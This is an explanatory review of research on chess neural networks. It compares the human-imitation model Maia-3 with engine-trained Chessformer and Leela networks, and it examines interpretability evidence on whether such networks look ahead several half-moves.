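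Some of the 635-point gap may come from differences other than copying an engine instead of people. The stronger network evaluates every legal move in turn, and in some clearly winning positions Stockfish chose among the network's best moves. The network was also trained on an evaluation of each legal move, typically about 30 per position, which provides much more information than a single human move.

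Ruoss and colleagues measured the effect of this last difference with small networks of 9 million weights. They trained one to predict only Stockfish's best move, as Maia predicts only the human's, and others to predict evaluations. With 40 million training examples each, the network that learned only the best move was about 250 to 260 points weaker than the others. The researchers think most of this gap would close if the network also learned how good the other moves were.

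Maia-3 and Leela-CF share an architecture but differ in more than their training target. Leela-CF is more than twice as large, has almost twice as many layers and trained for six times as many steps. It learned from engine self-play, which contains different positions than amateur blitz, and its target covers several moves per position. The extra layers alone probably don't explain much. When Ruoss and colleagues varied a network's depth while keeping its total size fixed, it solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers and 81.3% with 16.

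A better-matched pair is among the small networks that Monroe and colleagues trained to test their design:

| | Smallest Maia-3 | Small engine-trained Chessformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.9 million | 4.0 million |
| Layers and token width | 8 and 256 | 8 and 256 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 1.4 million |
| Accuracy on its own kind of move | 55.4% | 58.5% |
| Puzzles solved | not reported | 64.2% |

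Maia-3 predicts human moves about as accurately as the engine-trained network predicts Leela's. Compared with a simpler method that gives each square a fixed learned vector, the attention biases raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on human moves and 1.9 on Leela's. They also made the engine-trained network 83 rating points stronger.

Monroe and colleagues report no puzzle score or playing strength for any version of Maia-3. A puzzle score for the smallest version would isolate the effect of the target better than any other single number, because the networks being compared have the same size and depth, though the positions and the form of the target still differ. If the smallest Maia-3 solved, say, 30% of the same puzzles at a high rating setting, the architecture could hardly explain most of the gap. The test would be easy to run because the team's code lets Maia-3 play as an ordinary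 chess engine with an adjustable rating.

### Evidence on Maia-3's strength

In the 2026 comparison, the maker of Chessbook-1 found Maia-3 too strong at low ratings. Dziwniel and Lu provide more direct evidence from their own 23-million-weight networks, which use Maia-3's architecture. They sampled moves from these networks at temperature 1 in 329,000 positions from human games and used Stockfish to measure how many hundredths of a pawn each move lost.

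The people in those games lost an average of 60 hundredths of a pawn per move with more than half their time left and 136 with less than 5% left. The network that received the clock as input came within a few hundredths of the human average at every stage. Without the clock, the network played slightly too weakly when people had plenty of time and was too strong by 15 hundredths when they had almost none.

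A separate test used about 183,000 positions in which the player was short of time. In the most urgent of these, people blundered in 11.6% of cases, the network with the clock in 11.4%, and the one without it in 9.5%. When the first network's clock input was changed to show plenty of time, its rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. Maia-3 doesn't receive the clock and never trained on time trouble, so it probably also blunders less often than people do in these positions.

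These tests suggest that a Chessformer trained on people's moves and sampled at temperature 1 makes mistakes that are, on average, about as serious as people's. They are weaker evidence about results in whole games. An average over players rated 1200 to 2500 could hide a weakness like the one Allie showed against the strongest opponents, and always playing the model's top move instead of sampling would change the result.

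### Can an engine-trained Chessformer predict people?

Training a Chessformer on engine moves produced a strong player that was worse at predicting human moves. BT4, a Leela network with the Chessformer design, plays very well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it has the same depth and width as Leela-CF and that its policy alone won all five games against a player rated above 2100. But when Siu and Istead tested BT4 on Allie's blitz games, it matched only 41.3% of human moves, compared with 52.3% for Maia-2 and 56.4% for Allie. (The test included opening moves, so Allie's figure is higher than the 55.7% in its own paper.) Maia-3 was not part of this test, but it scored 57.1% on the filtered version, which excludes opening moves. This suggests that training a Chessformer on human moves instead of engine moves raises its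 accuracy at predicting human moves by roughly 15 percentage points.

The engine-trained network was still useful for predicting human moves. Siu and Istead kept BT4's weights fixed and trained additional layers that adjust its internal states according to a written description of the players and the game. The combined network, UniMaia, correctly predicted 55.5% of human moves on the same test. It was trained on only about 67 million human moves, compared with more than 9 billion for Maia-2. The added layers are large enough to have learned a good deal about human play themselves, but with so little data they probably relied heavily on what BT4 had learned from engine games.

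## How far ahead do human-imitation networks look?

Research on this question uses the word "depth" in three ways. Calculation depth is how many moves ahead a player works out before choosing. Look-ahead is how many future moves a network represents during a single pass. Layer depth is how many layers into the network a computation happens. None of these determines the others. Maia-3 sends every position through the same eight layers, whether the rating input is 700 or 2500 and whether the position calls for a recapture or a checkmate in three moves. A late layer may evaluate the current board, while an early one may detect a pattern that wins a queen two moves later.

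Studies of networks usually count half-moves, rather than the full moves that chess players count. A move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move make three half-moves, so a mate in two takes three half-moves and a mate in three takes five.

### People plan further ahead as they improve

Psychologists have long debated whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from look-ahead search (Gobet and Waters, 2023, *Searching for answers*). Chess is so complex that models of individual players' planning have had little success predicting their moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore studied a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

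Their model of a player quickly scores each position by its patterns of pieces, then searches the most promising continuations and drops those that score badly. Random noise and overlooked patterns let it make human-like mistakes. The researchers fitted the model's settings to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the search tree, counting both sides' moves. With the average settings, the model runs 636 rounds of search to look about five moves ahead, according to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. The model predicted 41% of people's moves in positions not used in the fitting. It also predicted, to some extent, how long people thought and which squares they looked at, which suggests that they were searching.

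In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and their strength rose by 90 Elo points in total. An estimated 36 of those points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, planning depth also grew with experience.

The increase in planning depth is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The fitted depths of four to six moves exceed what participants reported, and van Opheusden and colleagues note that the later moves in a plan are only loosely worked out. The model also tends to keep searching after its decision has settled. When people had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned slightly further ahead but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns.

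Pattern recognition may help people plan. Experts were better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that the model uses, and the researchers suggest that this lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time. The researchers expect chess experts to benefit from learning less obvious patterns too.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

The best evidence that a chess network can look ahead in a single pass comes from Leela, which learns from the results of a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a 15-layer, 109-million-weight version with its search turned off. Like Maia-3, this version has one token for each square, so researchers can examine what it stores about each one.

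"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 on Lichess because Leela solved them and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because it has looked ahead, its choice should depend on what it stores about h4, where nothing happens until the third half-move.

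To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example with one piece added. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's output but barely affected the weaker network's. They used a technique called activation patching, running Leela on the original position but replacing its internal numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. If the replacement made Leela less likely to choose the correct move, Leela had been using the information stored there.

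At layer 10, patching the square where the third half-move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first half-move lands, patching even the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

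Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third half-move's landing square back to the first's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They also trained a probe to predict where the third half-move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. Like the concept probes on Maia-2, this probe can't show whether the network uses the information, but the interventions show that Leela does.

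The puzzles are a narrow sample, since all are hard tactical positions that Leela solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study followed only one line of play in each position, so it didn't test whether Leela compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. For the seventh half-move, accuracy was low but better than on an untrained network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly split between two first moves. Patching the landing square of the third half-move in one line often made Leela favor the other line, so it seems to consider more than one.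 Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### A network can see a move and not play it

Leela sometimes represents a winning line but plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted Leela's internal state after each layer into move probabilities. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. Leela still represented the later moves of the winning line, and those representations influenced its output.

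The final layers increasingly favored safe moves, but the solutions were mostly sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal state to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search that generates Leela's training data would have put 93% of its visits on the correct move in these positions, so the training target did not cause these failures.

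*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar case in the Leela network BT4, which gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8%. Removing a seemingly unrelated white pawn raised the probability to 91.7%. A network's failure to play a winning move is therefore poor evidence that it failed to look ahead.

### Could human moves teach a network to look ahead?

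Unlike Leela, which learns from a search, a human-imitation network learns from the moves of people, who may have calculated before choosing them. If they did, a network that could work out the same consequences would predict their moves better.

The benefit should be much larger when the network imitates strong players. Suppose a sacrifice wins in half of a set of similar-looking positions and loses in the other half. Strong players make it 80% of the time when it wins and 5% when it loses. A network that can't tell the two cases apart does best by predicting 42.5% in both, for an average penalty of 0.68. If it can tell them apart, the penalty falls to 0.35. If weak players make the sacrifice 12% of the time when it wins and 8% when it loses, telling the cases apart reduces the penalty by only 0.002. That reduction is about 150 times smaller than for strong players, so training on weak players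 barely rewards the network for learning the difference.

However, a network might tell the cases apart without working out any continuation. In a smothered mate, a knight checkmates a king that its own pieces have boxed in. Experienced players recognize the arrangement at a glance, and a network trained on millions of games can learn it too. A network that has learned enough such patterns might reproduce, in a single pass, many of the moves that people find by calculation.

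*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can do much more than copy moves from similar positions. The researchers trained an image generator on three million puzzle solutions to mark the next move on a picture of the board. It found the right move in 56.0% of new puzzles, while copying the move from the most similar training position worked in 18.6%. The researchers also changed a single piece in some positions so that a different move became best. The model found the new best move 39.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying, but it kept its old move in 35.3% of cases. These results rule out simple copying, but they could come from a large stock of general patterns as easily as from internal calculation.

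Human games contain fewer examples of calculation than puzzles do, because many moves require little of it and blitz leaves players little time for it. Any calculation Maia learned from human games was incomplete, since adding search improved its predictions.

### What changes in Maia-3 as the rating rises

Litman's study of the 23-million-weight Maia-3 is the closest anyone has come to examining look-ahead in a human-imitation network. It measures layer depth and relies on the fact that changing the rating input leaves every weight the same. Maia-3 has 128 attention heads, 16 in each of its eight layers. Litman removed each head in turn at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500 and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. The score is the number the network calculates for each move before converting the scores into probabilities.

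The main measure is the average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of their effects:

center of mass = sum of (layer number × effect) / sum of effects

Suppose only two heads matter. Removing the one in layer 2 changes the move's score by 0.6, and removing the one in layer 7 changes it by 0.2. The center of mass is (2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.2) / 0.8, or 3.25. If a higher rating triples the effect of the layer 7 head, the center of mass rises to (2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.6) / 1.2, or 4.5, even though the effect of the layer 2 head has not changed.

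Litman first tested forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. The king has to escape, so the queen can be captured on the next move. In positions where Maia-3 preferred the fork at every rating, the center of mass moved deeper by 0.52 layers for pawns and rooks, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. For all four pieces, the center of mass rose at each of the 18 steps between ratings. For rook forks, it went from 3.13 to 3.63, with the layers numbered from 0 to 7.

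The heads behaved much like those in the two-head example. One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect on forks at every rating. For knight forks, the effects of one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 grew four- to eightfold as the rating rose, and at 2500 these two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head seems to link valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them. Litman suggests that at higher ratings the network adds specialized computations in later layers to a simpler one in an early layer.

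### Is the shift just growing confidence?

A higher rating also makes Maia-3 more confident in good moves, which might explain the shift. To test this, Litman tracked the most probable alternative to each fork. Its probability fell from 13–15% at a rating of 700 to 6–9% at 2500, but its center of mass still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Moves that simply lose a piece also became less likely, and their center of mass moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Quiet moves with no tactical purpose shifted too. Rising confidence in the measured move therefore can't explain the general trend.

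In a second measurement, with no heads removed, Litman converted the internal state at successive points in the network into a score for the fork and noted where the score first passed 75% of its final value. This point also moved deeper in nearly every case as the rating rose.

Both measures use the score of a single move, which is a weakness. If a head raises the scores of all moves equally, removing it changes the fork's score but none of the probabilities. Jenner and colleagues avoided this by measuring log odds, which depend on how a move compares with the others. Litman also removed only attention heads, not the second part of each layer, which processes every square separately.

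### Deeper layers without deeper planning

In these positions, Maia-3 already preferred the fork at a rating of 700, and at 2500 it uses later layers more to choose the same move. This shift doesn't show that the network looks further ahead at higher ratings, because winning the queen takes three half-moves at any rating.

Litman's test on Lichess puzzles is more informative because the puzzles' solutions differ in length. For each type of puzzle, the table shows how much further the center of mass moved for the solution than for the network's best other move in the same position. Each row covers 350 puzzles.

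| Type of puzzle | Extra shift (layers) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Very long solution without mate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Undefended piece | 0.235 | 0.182 to 0.286 |
| Smothered mate | 0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

The shift is not larger for longer solutions, although one would expect it to be if it reflected deeper planning. Mates in one, two and three moves shift by similar amounts. Puzzles with undefended pieces, which often take a single capture to win, shift about twice as much as mates in three. Sacrifices, which pay off only later, show no clear extra shift. Litman concludes that the kind of move predicts the shift, while the difficulty of the puzzle does not.

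These figures show only how the center of mass changes with the rating. The table wouldn't show whether Maia-3 uses later layers for mates in three than for mates in one at every rating. If the network rarely finds the mates in three, the center of mass for their solutions might also shift little, even if the network looks further ahead in positions it can solve.

The shift is also concentrated at low ratings. Between 47 and 69% of it, depending on the forking piece, occurs from 700 to 1100, although each 100-point step changes the rating input by the same amount. By contrast, adding search to the original Maias helped most with stronger players. If layer depth tracked how far ahead players calculate, more of the shift would probably come at higher ratings.

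Litman notes that the direction matches the human result, in which expertise increased planning depth. But van Opheusden and colleagues attributed less of their players' improvement to deeper planning than to overlooking fewer patterns. The later heads seem to detect particular arrangements of pieces, so the growth in their influence may resemble that improvement in attention at least as closely as it resembles deeper planning.

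### The missing test

No one seems to have published a direct test of how far ahead a human-imitation network looks, or puzzle scores for such a network broken down by solution length. Tang and colleagues examined a single mate in one, and the Lichess blogger's puzzle test of three Maias gave only ratings for the whole set. *ChessArena* (2025) reports overall puzzle scores of 74.6% for Maia 1100 and 55.6% for o3, the best language model it tested, but overall scores don't show how performance varies with solution length.

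Comparing how often a network solves short and long puzzles would be a misleading way to measure how far ahead it looks. A network that finds each move of a solution 80% of the time completes 80% of one-move solutions but only 51% of three-move solutions, even if it looks equally far ahead in both. It would be better to score only the first move and to compare puzzles that people find equally difficult. The first move should also not be an obvious check or capture, which a network could choose without looking ahead.

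Researchers could also study this question in four-in-a-row, where they already have estimates of how far ahead players plan. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* used networks to estimate how accurately any model could predict human moves in that game. Researchers could train similar networks separately on the moves of shallow and deep planners, then test whether the networks trained on deep planners represent moves further ahead.

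The most direct test would be to repeat Jenner and colleagues' activation patching on Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues found internal features in Maia-3 that respond to forks and pins on particular squares, but they write that how its attention supports planning needs deeper analysis. Researchers could take puzzles that Maia-3 solves at both the 700 and 2500 rating settings and patch the landing square of the third half-move at each setting. A clear effect at either setting would show that imitating people can produce look-ahead, and a larger effect at 2500 would suggest that the network uses look-ahead more when it imitates stronger players.
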